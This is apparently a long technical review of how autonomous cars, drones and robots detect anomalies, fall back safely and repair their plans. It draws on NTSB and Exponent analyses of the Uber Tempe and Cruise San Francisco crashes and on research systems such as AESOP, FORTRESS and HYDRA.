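Language models can now replace many of the handwritten rules. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* uses a model as a vehicle's fault monitor, instructing it to check whether each observed object could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. In one case the model flagged a green balloon because the car might mistake it for a green traffic light, a risk that an engineer would be unlikely to write a rule for.

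### The Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
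| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

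Radar supplied the first label, and lidar supplied the rest. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it usually predicted that the object would stay still. When the label stayed the same, the software predicted that an object labelled as a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

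The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second because Uber, concerned about false alarms, had designed it to do so and was relying on the human operator to act. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the collision.

The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's limitations, which included failing to classify the pedestrian and predict her path. It also criticised Uber's safety culture and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

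The NTSB's figures allow an estimate of whether a monitor of the labels could have prevented the crash. If a monitor had raised an alarm when the same object's label changed for the third time, it would have done so about 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was some 72 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, so a full stop would have taken about 42 metres. If the car had braked at the alarm, it could have stopped with about 30 metres to spare.

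But the right threshold is easy to choose after a crash. We can't tell from one crash how many bushes and plastic bags the system also relabels three times on an ordinary drive. Uber was already worried about false alarms.

Such a monitor also has to establish that all the labels belong to one object. Standard tracking programs link two detections only if they have the same label. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) describes a monitor that ignores labels when it links detections, which lets it find mislabeled objects. On public driving data, this monitor and another that looks for objects in unexpected places filtered out problematic predictions with a success rate of 84%.

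After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

Gilpin also simulated the crash. Her system judged the vision output unreasonable because the labels kept changing, accepted the lidar detection of a large moving object, and advised the car to veer and slow down. However, she supplied the changing labels herself and attributed them to vision, while in the NTSB's record nearly all of them came from lidar. The simulation therefore shows that the synthesizer can settle such a disagreement, but not that one of the real car's subsystems was right all along.

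### Predicting a perception system's mistakes

Researchers can train a second model, instead of writing rules, to predict when a perception system is about to be wrong. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) trains a small network to read an object detector's internal features and predict whether the detector has missed at least one object in the current frame.

Tests of the model used two detectors and two sets of driving images. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen frame with an error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen frame without one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. The model scored between 0.72 and 0.91, higher than the earlier methods in all four combinations of detector and image set.

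The model missed 3% to 21% of faulty frames, depending on the combination tested. It missed 3% in the combination where its AUROC was lowest, at 0.72, and together these figures imply that it also flagged at least a quarter of the error-free frames. It missed 21% in the combination where its AUROC was highest, although two simpler methods missed only 6% there. A model that ranks frames well can therefore still raise poor alarms, because the alarms also depend on the threshold. All the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform in unfamiliar surroundings.

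Monitoring a system may not require looking inside it. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared monitors that read a network's internal features with monitors that use only information visible from outside, such as the car's speed and the network's output. It tested both kinds on LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around a car, and VAD, which plans the car's path.

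| System | Failure to predict | AUROC, internal features | AUROC, outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet | Lanes more than 0.5 m off on average | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| VAD | Path more than 2 m off on average | 0.868 | 0.924 |

Adding the internal features to the outside information brought no statistically clear improvement. This suggests that operators may be able to monitor a component without those features when its maker keeps its workings secret.

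The monitors are still far from reliable. After the outside monitor rejected the 40% of LaneSegNet's frames it rated riskiest, 23% of the remaining frames were failures. The test also excluded frames in which no predicted lane matched a real one, and these may be the worst failures.

### Shared blind spots and unreliable monitors

A monitor is of little use if it fails whenever the thing it checks fails. If a detector and its monitor each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. But if half of each one's misses come from something that causes both to miss, such as darkness, both miss about 1 pedestrian in 200. A language model used as the monitor is even less useful if it receives only a list of the objects a camera has detected, because it cannot detect a pedestrian who is missing from the list.

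Monitors can share errors with each other too. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that check whether a driving model's stated reasoning matches the path it plans. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, adding information about the lanes raised the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real mismatches caught, from 0.61 to 0.82. But when a smaller model judged a car whose stated plan was to keep its distance, it wrongly raised an alarm both with and without the lane information. Both times, it treated gentle acceleration as a sign that the car was closing the gap.

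The car in Tempe had a more independent check, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber's software disabled it whenever that software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber has since resolved the conflict, changing its radar frequencies and keeping Volvo's system on.

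Monitors also need to be checked. The human operator of Uber's test car was the main safeguard in an emergency, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. A camera recorded this, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings. It later installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away and sends a report to a supervisor, though someone still has to check that the supervisor reads the reports.

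No final layer is perfect, but engineers can make a monitor simpler than the component it checks, and they can test it. For example, they could occasionally feed it a mislabelled object, as Gilpin did with nuScenes, and check whether it raises an alarm.

### When every part works

The software in Tempe reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and inspectors found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The tracker discarded old positions and the system delayed braking by design. Gilpin considers the root cause of the crash to be a failure of communication between subsystems, rather than a failure within one of them. The NTSB's findings are broader and include the software's design, the disabled braking system and Uber's oversight of its operators.

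Model-based diagnosis could easily have found nothing wrong. If its model of normal behaviour only repeats the specification, a tracker that discards an object's history as specified counts as normal. The model must also include expectations for the whole system, for example that an object's predicted path should match where it goes next.

The software in Tempe repeatedly failed that test, predicting that the woman would stay still as she kept walking. A monitor that compared each prediction with her next position could have detected the mismatch without classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. It would have needed its own record of her positions, because the tracker discarded them whenever her label changed.

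## Acting safely before the event is understood

A monitor can raise an alarm long before a robot has diagnosed the problem, and the robot has to do something in the meantime. In Tempe, Uber's software did nothing for one second after detecting an emergency. Engineers can prepare a first response that needs no diagnosis, but it has to suit the machine and the place and come early enough.

### One rule for two machines

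Besides their rule about getting away from danger, Marron and colleagues propose the rule "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". As with "danger", engineers have to define the terms for each machine. A car on a motorway should reduce its speed without stopping, since a stop in a fast lane would risk a collision from behind, while a delivery robot in a factory yard can stop completely. For both machines, a high novelty score or a label that keeps changing could count as a failure to understand.

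Marron and colleagues also propose giving systems both goals and responsibilities. An automated taxi whose only goal is to reach the destination might give up at a blocked road and leave its passenger there. If it is also responsible for the passenger's safety, it should call another taxi or drive the passenger to a railway station.

Such rules can conflict. A driver who slowed down because he did not understand the Japanese tsunami would have followed one rule and broken the other. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and that again requires some foresight.

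### Switching while there is still room to stop

Control engineers have a standard design for making a machine respond safely before it is too late. They developed it in the 1990s under the name Simplex, and related designs are now called runtime assurance. The machine has two controllers. The advanced one, perhaps a neural network, normally runs the machine, although nobody has proved it safe. The simple one can do little more than bring the machine to a safe state, but engineers have verified that it will do so from a known range of starting conditions. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the machine is within that range and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves it. The monitor does not have to identify why the advanced controller went wrong.

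Suppose a yard robot moves at $v = 1.5$ metres per second. Its brakes take $t_r = 0.4$ seconds to respond and then slow it at $a = 1$ m/s². Its stopping distance is

$$d = v t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 0.6 + 1.125 \approx 1.73 \text{ metres}$$

If the monitor runs every 0.2 seconds, the robot covers another 0.3 metres between checks, so the monitor has to switch away from the advanced controller as soon as an obstacle is within about 2.03 metres. If a check finds an obstacle 2.1 metres away, the advanced controller can stay in control, because 1.8 metres will remain at the next check, which is still enough room to stop. Switching at 1.5 metres would be too late, even if the brakes never failed.

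Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance by about two-thirds, to 0.58 metres, because the second term depends on the square of the speed. This is a good reason to slow down at the first doubtful reading.

The guarantee covers only what the engineers modelled. If the yard is wet and the brakes slow the robot at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 2.85 metres to stop. The monitor will still switch at 2.03 metres, so the robot will hit the obstacle at about 0.9 metres per second. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety filters of this general kind need a precise model of the environment and an explicit definition of failure, which are not always available in open-world settings. A simple controller might land a drone on a burning roof if nobody had listed burning roofs as places to avoid.

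### Minimal risk conditions

For an automated car, the safe state is usually a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that the car enters when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The remaining risk depends on where the car can stop. A lay-by is safer than a junction, but the car must still be able to reach it safely.

The robotaxi company Cruise (2024), which General Motors mostly owned, ranked faults in its cars by how much driving ability remained.

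| Level | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault, full driving ability | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, then returns for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts its driving ability at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | A secondary system slows the car gradually and steers it away from places such as junctions |
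| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

At level 4, a secondary system takes over from the main one, as in the Simplex design. At level 5, the car may stop in the middle of traffic, because nobody can rely on it to do anything more.

These levels concern faults in the car itself, and Cruise's software chose its response to a collision separately. The company's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the response depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

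### The San Francisco collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the causes of the collision. Cruise released both reports but redacted parts of Exponent's.

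The pedestrian landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment the car could have avoided her by braking. The car was then 6.55 metres from the point of contact and moving at 18.4 mph. It began braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The Cruise car's cameras had recorded an earlier warning when the Nissan struck the pedestrian, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The software had predicted the paths of both and compared them with the car's own, but it did not account for a possible collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian. Exponent's figures imply that the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking within about two seconds of the first impact. Exponent concluded more cautiously that contact might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first collision, and that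 a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Still, the software could have followed a rule to slow down after any violent event nearby without predicting where she would land.

The car first stopped 1.8 seconds after contact, with the pedestrian underneath. It then dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

Two errors led to this second movement. The software had an inaccurate record of the pedestrian's position, so it misclassified the impact as a side collision and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where pulling over should have ended at once. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and drove on.

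One of the cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. A check on the car's own wheels finally stopped it. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. The software registered this as a degraded state and commanded an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after hitting her.

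Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, since a car that stops in traffic may cause another one. But it is dangerous if someone is under the car, and Cruise's software had lost track of the pedestrian and relied on that inaccurate record when it decided to pull over. A Simplex design has the same weakness if its monitor relies on the faulty perception that misled the advanced controller. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

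Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving software and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car still. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, 950 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would have between about one such collision every two years and nearly five a year.

Staying still can also be wrong, because the car might be on a level crossing or on fire. A safer design would check the assumptions behind each fallback before using it, for example by using a sensor under the car to check that nobody is there.

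### Keeping several ways out open

A large language model may have enough general knowledge to judge which fallback suits a strange scene, but it takes time to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced AESOP, a system that keeps a machine safe while it waits. A fast detector gives each scene an anomaly score. If the score is high, a language model starts to work out whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which of several prepared fallbacks to use. A delivery drone might be able to land in a car park or an open field, but by the time the model has chosen the car park, the drone may no longer be able to reach it.

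AESOP's planner therefore keeps updating several paths at once. One leads to the delivery point, and each of the others ends in a different recovery region within a fixed time $T$. Let $u^i_{t+k}$ be the command that recovery plan $i$ gives $k$ steps from now. For any two recovery plans $i$ and $j$, the planner requires

$$u^i_{t+k} = u^j_{t+k} \quad \text{during the first } K \text{ steps}$$

where $K$ is the longest that the language model may take to answer. All the recovery plans begin with the same commands and branch only afterwards. After an alarm, the drone follows the shared part, and every branch is still available when the answer arrives. The delivery path also has to share its first command with the recovery plans, so that the drone never takes a step that leaves it with no way out.

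In simulation, $K$ was 1.5 seconds, $T$ was 4 seconds and the drone averaged about 2.5 metres per second. The shared part of the recovery plans made the drone descend and slow down. The planner slowed the drone because a slower drone can reach more places, although nobody had programmed a rule to slow down in strange situations.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the region the language model had chosen. A planner that prepared fallbacks but did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and one that planned a recovery only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%.

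The paper proves that the machine will reach the chosen region if the model of its motion is correct and the answer arrives within $K$. The proof doesn't cover whether that region is a good choice. In a separate test on text descriptions of an air taxi's surroundings, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and in 10% of the harmless ones. In the hardware timings, it took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A drone can hover while it waits for the answer, but a car on a motorway would travel more than half a kilometre in 19 seconds.

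### Doing the slow reasoning in advance

Ganai and colleagues shortened the wait by doing the slow reasoning before an emergency. Their system, FORTRESS, queries large models during normal operation. One model marks possible landing places in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs, and the system stores their coordinates. Another lists broad kinds of failure, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, a faster embedding model compares descriptions of nearby places with this list, and a planner looks for a path that avoids any places that match.

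On a real drone, FORTRESS took 5.8 seconds to find landing places and 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model, to list the kinds of failure. It did both before the alarm. After the alarm, the safety check took 0.011 seconds and planning took 1.28 seconds.

The list of failures works rather like the abstract word "danger" in Marron and colleagues' rules, but the embedding model determines which scenes the list covers. For ANYmal, a four-legged robot in a room under construction, a person or a ladder alone was acceptable, but a person on a ladder matched "worker injury".

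Ganai and colleagues compared FORTRESS with reasoning models that judged directly from a description of the scene whether it was safe. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous descriptions caught and the share of safe ones accepted.

| Method | Boat (synthetic data) | Car (synthetic data) | ANYmal (real data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 97% | 89% | 73% |
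| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 81% | 90% | 66% |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 72% | 78% | 90% |
| Asking o3-mini directly | 83% | 83% | 87% |
| Asking o4-mini directly | 76% | 86% | 85% |

FORTRESS has the best score in every column, but with a different embedding model each time, and an engineer has to choose one before deploying the robot. With Voyage AI's embeddings, it had the best score on boats but did worse than both reasoning models on the real robot. With those embeddings, it averaged 86% over the three columns, compared with 84% for o3-mini, so its clearer advantage is speed.

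Engineers still have to write the system's general fallback strategies, such as landing on an empty roof. The system treats unsafe areas as fixed circles, so it does not account for moving obstacles or wind.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts the fast-and-slow approach to small autonomous vessels. Draft rules from the International Maritime Organization would require a ship outside its permitted operating conditions to enter a predefined fallback state, notify the operator and allow an immediate override. In the paper's system, a program draws numbered paths over open water on the camera image, and a vision-language model picks one or holds position. The model can't create its own path, which limits the harm from a bad answer. But it can take account of a flag that warns of divers, whereas ordinary collision avoidance deals only with the positions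 and movements of vessels.

They tested the system on 40 harbour scenes. Models that responded in under 10 seconds were almost as good at scene understanding as slower ones, and the chosen manoeuvres kept the vessel further from fires than methods based on geometry alone did. They also tested the full sequence in a live harbour run, from the alert to the manoeuvre to an operator taking over by joystick. The evidence for the fast detector comes only from a small separate experiment. Christensen and colleagues cite an experiment on inland vessels in which operators could need more than 20 seconds to take over, so a model that responds in under 10 seconds could choose a manoeuvre before they take over.

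### Eight requirements

Wray and colleagues list eight requirements for an agent that faces events outside its design scope, and argue that no existing approach satisfies all of them. The right-hand column shows which approaches they criticise under each requirement.

| Requirement | Approaches that fall short |
|---|---|
| 1. Survive where one failure may be final | Long deliberation, slow learning, fixed fallbacks |
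| 2. Act where some steps are irreversible | Returning to familiar situations |
| 3. Handle long tasks with many objectives | None named |
| 4. Cope with a partial view of the situation | None named |
| 5. Learn new strategies and change old ones | Relying on broad prior knowledge |
| 6. React fast or think longer, as the moment demands | Long deliberation, choosing by type of novelty, deliberating up to a fixed time limit |
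| 7. Persevere with the task at the first encounter | Long deliberation, fixed fallbacks, returning to familiar situations |
| 8. Improve after only a few encounters | Fixed fallbacks, returning to familiar situations, deliberating up to a fixed time limit |

A drone that returns to base whenever something strange happens may survive, but it abandons its task and will do the same thing next time. Wray and colleagues think that having a robot replan up to a time limit and then use a fallback is close to a solution. Their main objection is that a limit set in advance may not suit the situation.

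They argue their case without any tests and do not discuss AESOP. AESOP partly addresses the complaint about time limits, because its planner adjusts the machine's movement so that it has time to wait. It also lets the machine continue its task if the anomaly turns out to be harmless. But neither AESOP nor FORTRESS can learn from one emergency how to respond better to the next, so both still fall short of the eighth requirement. That requirement matters over a machine's working life, but a fallback can protect people in the first emergency even if the machine learns nothing from it.

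### Choosing a response by appraisal

Wray and colleagues base their own proposal on appraisal theories of emotion. According to these theories, people quickly evaluate an event on a few general dimensions, such as how new and urgent it is, whether it helps or hinders their goals, and how much control they have over it. An unexpected event that someone can't control may bring relief if it helps their goals, and fear if it doesn't. Wray and colleagues are interested less in the emotions than in the evaluations, which they want an agent to use when choosing a way of deciding, such as a quick rule of thumb or careful planning.

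Suppose a yard robot encounters an object it can't identify. If the object is lying in the lane and the robot is standing still, there is no urgency and the robot has several options, so it should investigate. If the object is rolling towards it, the robot should reverse at once without planning. If the object is behind a fence and doesn't affect the delivery, the robot can carry on.

The approach also suggests that the Cruise car should have waited and investigated after its first stop, because it had just hit something, a person's life might have been at stake, and it had no urgent reason to move. However, it would have had to judge the stakes correctly, using software that had already lost track of the pedestrian.

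Wray and colleagues present no implementation and describe their proposal as a hypothesis they plan to test. They leave open how an agent should calculate each appraisal and how it should learn which way of deciding suits each combination of appraisals. For them, a key test is whether an agent can apply what it has learned about this in one domain to another. Nobody appears to have published such a test since.

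## Using general knowledge to interpret the event and repair the plan

After a robot has stopped safely, it has to work out what it is facing and whether its plan will still work before it can go on to deliver its package. The robot needs prior knowledge to do this, which engineers can write down or the robot can get from a language model. In both cases, some of the knowledge may be wrong in the new situation.

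### What a system needs to know in advance

Marron and colleagues recommend giving a system general knowledge of its own sensors and actuators, in a form that many parts of its software can use. Suppose a yard robot has an arm for loading packages. If only the loading routine can move the arm, the robot can't use the arm to lift a fallen branch out of its lane. If a shared record lists the arm's reach and maximum load, an automated planner can combine arm movements with any other action, even though nobody wrote a routine for branches.

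To investigate strange objects, a robot may also need more sensors and actuators than its normal work requires, or access to external ones such as security cameras. Designers have to pay for these before they know what the robot will use them on.

The system also needs to know everyday physics, such as gravity, friction and impact, and something about how familiar things behave. For example, Marron and colleagues note that a box on the floor won't start moving on its own, but a person might. An electric scooter can exceed a person's top walking speed within seconds.

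A robot can use general knowledge about how things move to choose a safety margin. It can drive past a box 6 metres from its path, but it should slow down for a person at the same distance, who could walk into its path within 3 seconds at 2 metres per second. If the robot can't tell whether something is a covered crate or a crouching worker, it should plan for a worker.

### Describing an object without naming it

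These rules help only if the robot can connect them to the object in front of it, which may not belong to any class it knows. One solution is to record objects by their properties, as in Marron and colleagues' snake example, which builds on work by Parsons and Wand.

Suppose the yard robot records an object as half a metre high, cold, and easy to move with a light push. One of its rules lets it push aside anything that is cold and moves easily. The robot can then clear its lane without identifying the object as a carton. If the operator later defines "litter" by similar properties, the old record will fit the new class without change.

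When the robot knows only some of an object's properties, its response depends on whether the rule requires one property or all of them. The snake rule requires only one of three, so crawling alone is enough for a warning, but the robot would have to rule out crawling, big eyes and big teeth before treating an animal as safe. If the rule required all three, the robot would ignore the snake until it had seen the snake's eyes and teeth. Requiring only one property is safer for hazards, though it causes more false alarms.

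The robot still needs a list of properties and sensors that can measure them. Without a temperature sensor, it can't record that a pipe is hot. But a short list of properties can describe a very large number of objects, so engineers are more likely to succeed in writing a useful list of properties than in listing every object.

### Repairing the model before the plan

Suppose the robot decides to clear its lane by giving the box a shove. Its model of the yard sets the friction between box and ground at 0.2. A box that starts sliding at speed $v$ should stop after

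$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity, 9.8 m/s². At 2 metres per second, the box should slide 1.02 metres, just far enough to clear the lane. It stops after 0.41 metres.

The usual remedy is to make a new plan from the current position. The box has another 0.61 metres to go, so the planner calculates a gentler shove of 1.55 metres per second. This moves the box only 0.24 metres. Every new plan will fall short in the same way, because the planner is still using the wrong value for friction.

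Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, explain that replanning assumes the model is accurate enough and that noise or a rare event caused the failure. Their agent, HYDRA, can also repair the model. Stern, Piotrowski and colleagues (2022) describe an early version of HYDRA.

HYDRA's model is written in PDDL+, a language for describing actions, events and continuous processes. In Angry Birds, for example, a bird's flight is a process and its collision with a block is an event. The model describes them separately, so HYDRA can change one without changing the other. The model also contains assumptions about things the game doesn't show, such as gravity and how much damage a pig can take. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) gives the mass of each type of bird as another example.

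After carrying out a plan, HYDRA compares the states it expected with the states it observed. For one agent, the inconsistency score is

$$C = \sum_i \gamma^i \, \lVert s_i^{\text{observed}} - s_i^{\text{expected}} \rVert$$

where $s_i$ is the state at step $i$. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight because prediction errors build up over time. If the score exceeds a threshold, HYDRA makes small edits to the model, such as raising one number by a fixed amount, and simulates the old plan again after each edit. It keeps searching until an edited model brings the score below the threshold, and then makes a new plan with that model.

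For the box, the score can be the difference between the predicted and observed stopping distances. If each edit changes the friction by 0.1, the search goes as follows.

| Friction in the model | Predicted distance | Difference from the observed 0.41 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.02 m | 0.61 m |
| 0.3 | 0.68 m | 0.27 m |
| 0.4 | 0.51 m | 0.10 m |
| 0.5 | 0.41 m | 0.00 m |

The planner calculates that, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the box must leave the arm at 2.45 metres per second to slide the remaining 0.61 metres. If the arm can't shove it that fast, the robot can push the box all the way instead.

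Other edits besides friction would also explain why the box stopped after 0.41 metres, such as gravity of 24.5 m/s² or a faulty arm that shoved the box at 1.26 metres per second instead of 2. The robot can check the arm by measuring the box's speed with its camera. Confusing friction with gravity wouldn't affect the next shove, because they affect the distance only through their product. It would matter if the robot planned to lift the box, which would be two and a half times as heavy under the higher gravity.

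### Tests of HYDRA

Mohan and colleagues used HYDRA in a version of CartPole where the cart can move in four directions, in Angry Birds, and in a Minecraft-based game where the agent must craft a pogo stick. They report that it adapted to certain types of novelty after only a few interactions. People can inspect its repairs because each one changes a named part of the model.

Each test trial introduced at most one change, which stayed in place. Mohan and colleagues justify the limit of one change by analogy with machine faults, since two independent faults are much less likely to occur together than one. Outdoors, however, changes are often not independent, since a storm can bring slippery ground, strong wind and poor visibility at once.

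*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2024) applied HYDRA to a simulated military mission in which several aircraft must destroy a ground target while avoiding surface-to-air missiles. Each campaign has 20 battles, with a change introduced at a random point. The table gives results from the more realistic of two simulators. In every row, an agent without detection or repair never destroyed the target after the change.

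| Change | Target destroyed by HYDRA, before | Target destroyed by HYDRA, after | HYDRA's aircraft surviving, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site that the aircraft must not hit is near the target | 100% | 5% | 100% |
| Enemy missiles have a longer range | 78% | 9% | 64% |
| The target is harder to destroy | 83% | 64% | 93% |
| Severe weather covers part of the route | 100% | 71% | 100% |

The 5% in the first row is a good result, because Chao and colleagues designed HYDRA to abort the mission when an attack would endanger a protected site. After the change, the agent without repair hit the site in every battle, while HYDRA hit it in only 5%.

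With the longer-range missiles, HYDRA mostly failed at its task but lost fewer aircraft. Without the repair step, none survived. In the simpler simulator, HYDRA destroyed the target in every battle after this change, but only half of its aircraft survived.

Before anything changed, HYDRA missed the target in 22% and 17% of the battles in the second and third rows, and its false-alarm rates were the same. It probably mistook ordinary bad luck for a novelty. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their planning model doesn't yet cover all of the simulator's normal randomness.

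HYDRA sometimes found a repair that worked even though its diagnosis was wrong. When enemy jets changed their patrol area or a new type of jet appeared, it inferred that the enemy's missiles had a longer range. It then planned a route further from the launcher, which also happened to avoid the jets. If the jets later moved to the new route, HYDRA would need another repair. A correct diagnosis would have led it to watch the jets.

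### Drawing conclusions from a knowledge base

Muhammad and colleagues built an agent for the pogo-stick game that uses logical inference instead of simulated physics. If a new observation contradicts its knowledge base of facts and rules, the agent removes the smallest set of statements that restores consistency, adds the observation, and works out what follows.

In one experiment, the agent had collected all its ingredients when a fence appeared around the crafting table. It had never encountered a fence, and its knowledge base predicted empty air there. It recorded the fence as a new material. The agent assumes it can break any material unless it has a fact to the contrary, as it does for bedrock, so its new plan included breaking through the fence. On average it needed 90.4 steps to finish, compared with 87.7 when there was no fence.

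An agent told to expect the fence took 94.8 steps. Muhammad and colleagues think the extra knowledge made the planning problem more complex, so the planner found less efficient routes.

The default assumption was a guess and could be wrong, so Muhammad and colleagues divide the knowledge base into three levels. Working knowledge lasts for one task, episodic knowledge carries over to later attempts at the same task, and universal knowledge applies to every task. The agent can try out a new belief at the working level and move it to a more permanent level only after verifying it.

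An independent team tested the agent on 180 scenarios that it had kept secret from the developers. The agent raised no false alarms and detected 84.5% of the novelties on average. It detected between 90% and 100% of new kinds of object, depending on the difficulty, but only 64% to 68% of changes to the properties of familiar ones. It missed some changes to the material of walls because it had no expectations about what walls were made of.

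The results for finishing the task are harder to interpret. The paper gives average scores of 76% to 91% for the six combinations of novelty type and difficulty, but an overall average of 56%, which is too low to be right if it covers the same trials.

The agent also didn't explore. If a new kind of tree gave more wood, it kept using the old kind. If only new trees were available and it didn't recognise them as trees, it couldn't get wood.

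### Searching for another way to act

Goel and colleagues add exploration to this design, and neural networks to detect unfamiliar images and unusual behaviour by other characters. They classify novelties by their effect on the task. A *prohibitive* novelty prevents the agent from finding a working plan until it accounts for the novelty. An *obstructive* one makes an action fail, and a *beneficial* one allows a shorter plan.

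The paper's example of a prohibitive novelty outside the game is a self-driving car that reaches a river and finds the bridge closed. A ferry could take it across, but the car has no concept of a ferry. Planning routes over roads and bridges won't help until the car learns what a ferry does.

When an action stops working, such as breaking trees into logs, the agent records that the action has no effect and looks for a plan that doesn't need it. It may also repeat the action in case it failed by chance. If neither helps, it tries adding preconditions, such as holding a tool, which it already knows it needs for mining other materials. It can also try different actions on the same tree, or the same action on a different kind of tree. As a last resort, it uses reinforcement learning to find a new way of getting the logs.

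General knowledge shortens this search. The agent tries a tool early because tools matter for similar actions, and it tries an oak after a birch because both are trees.

The developers knew 216 of the full evaluation's 288 novelties while they were building the agent. Goel and colleagues report that the agent completed its tasks efficiently while handling concealed novelties. A planner without novelty handling scored within 15% of the agent's score before the changes, but did much worse afterwards.

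They also tested the image detector separately and found it less reliable on the concealed novelties. They had set its threshold so that 95% of its alarms were real in tests with the novelties they knew, but with the concealed ones, only 85% were. It caught 85% of the novel images but also flagged about 30% of the ordinary ones. Its alarms are also hard to act on, because the detector doesn't give the planner any properties of the object to reason about.

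### Language models as a source of general knowledge

Nobody can write down everything a robot might need to know about ferries, fences and wet cartons. Language models have learned about all of these from text, so several research groups use them instead of a handwritten knowledge base or alongside one.

*Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* combines a language model with a conventional planner that has a formal description of the robot's skills. A monitor checks for situations that might stop the plan from working. When one arises, the system draws on the language model for common sense. If a service robot can't find a mug, for example, the model might suggest a glass. The planner still has to find a sequence of actions that the robot can carry out, or report that there is no solution.

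General knowledge can also mislead an agent when the situation is unusual. Singh and colleagues changed their computer environments so that each change broke an assumption behind a solution that had previously worked. For example, an agent might try to save its work in a normally writable folder that has become read-only. Across seven models, the average success rate fell by 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points on three sets of tasks.

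Telling the models what had changed, without telling them what to do about it, recovered much of the lost performance. So in many cases the models' knowledge was enough to solve the problem once they had the right diagnosis. The test creators chose changes that would break a known solution, so these results don't show how often ordinary changes cause failures.

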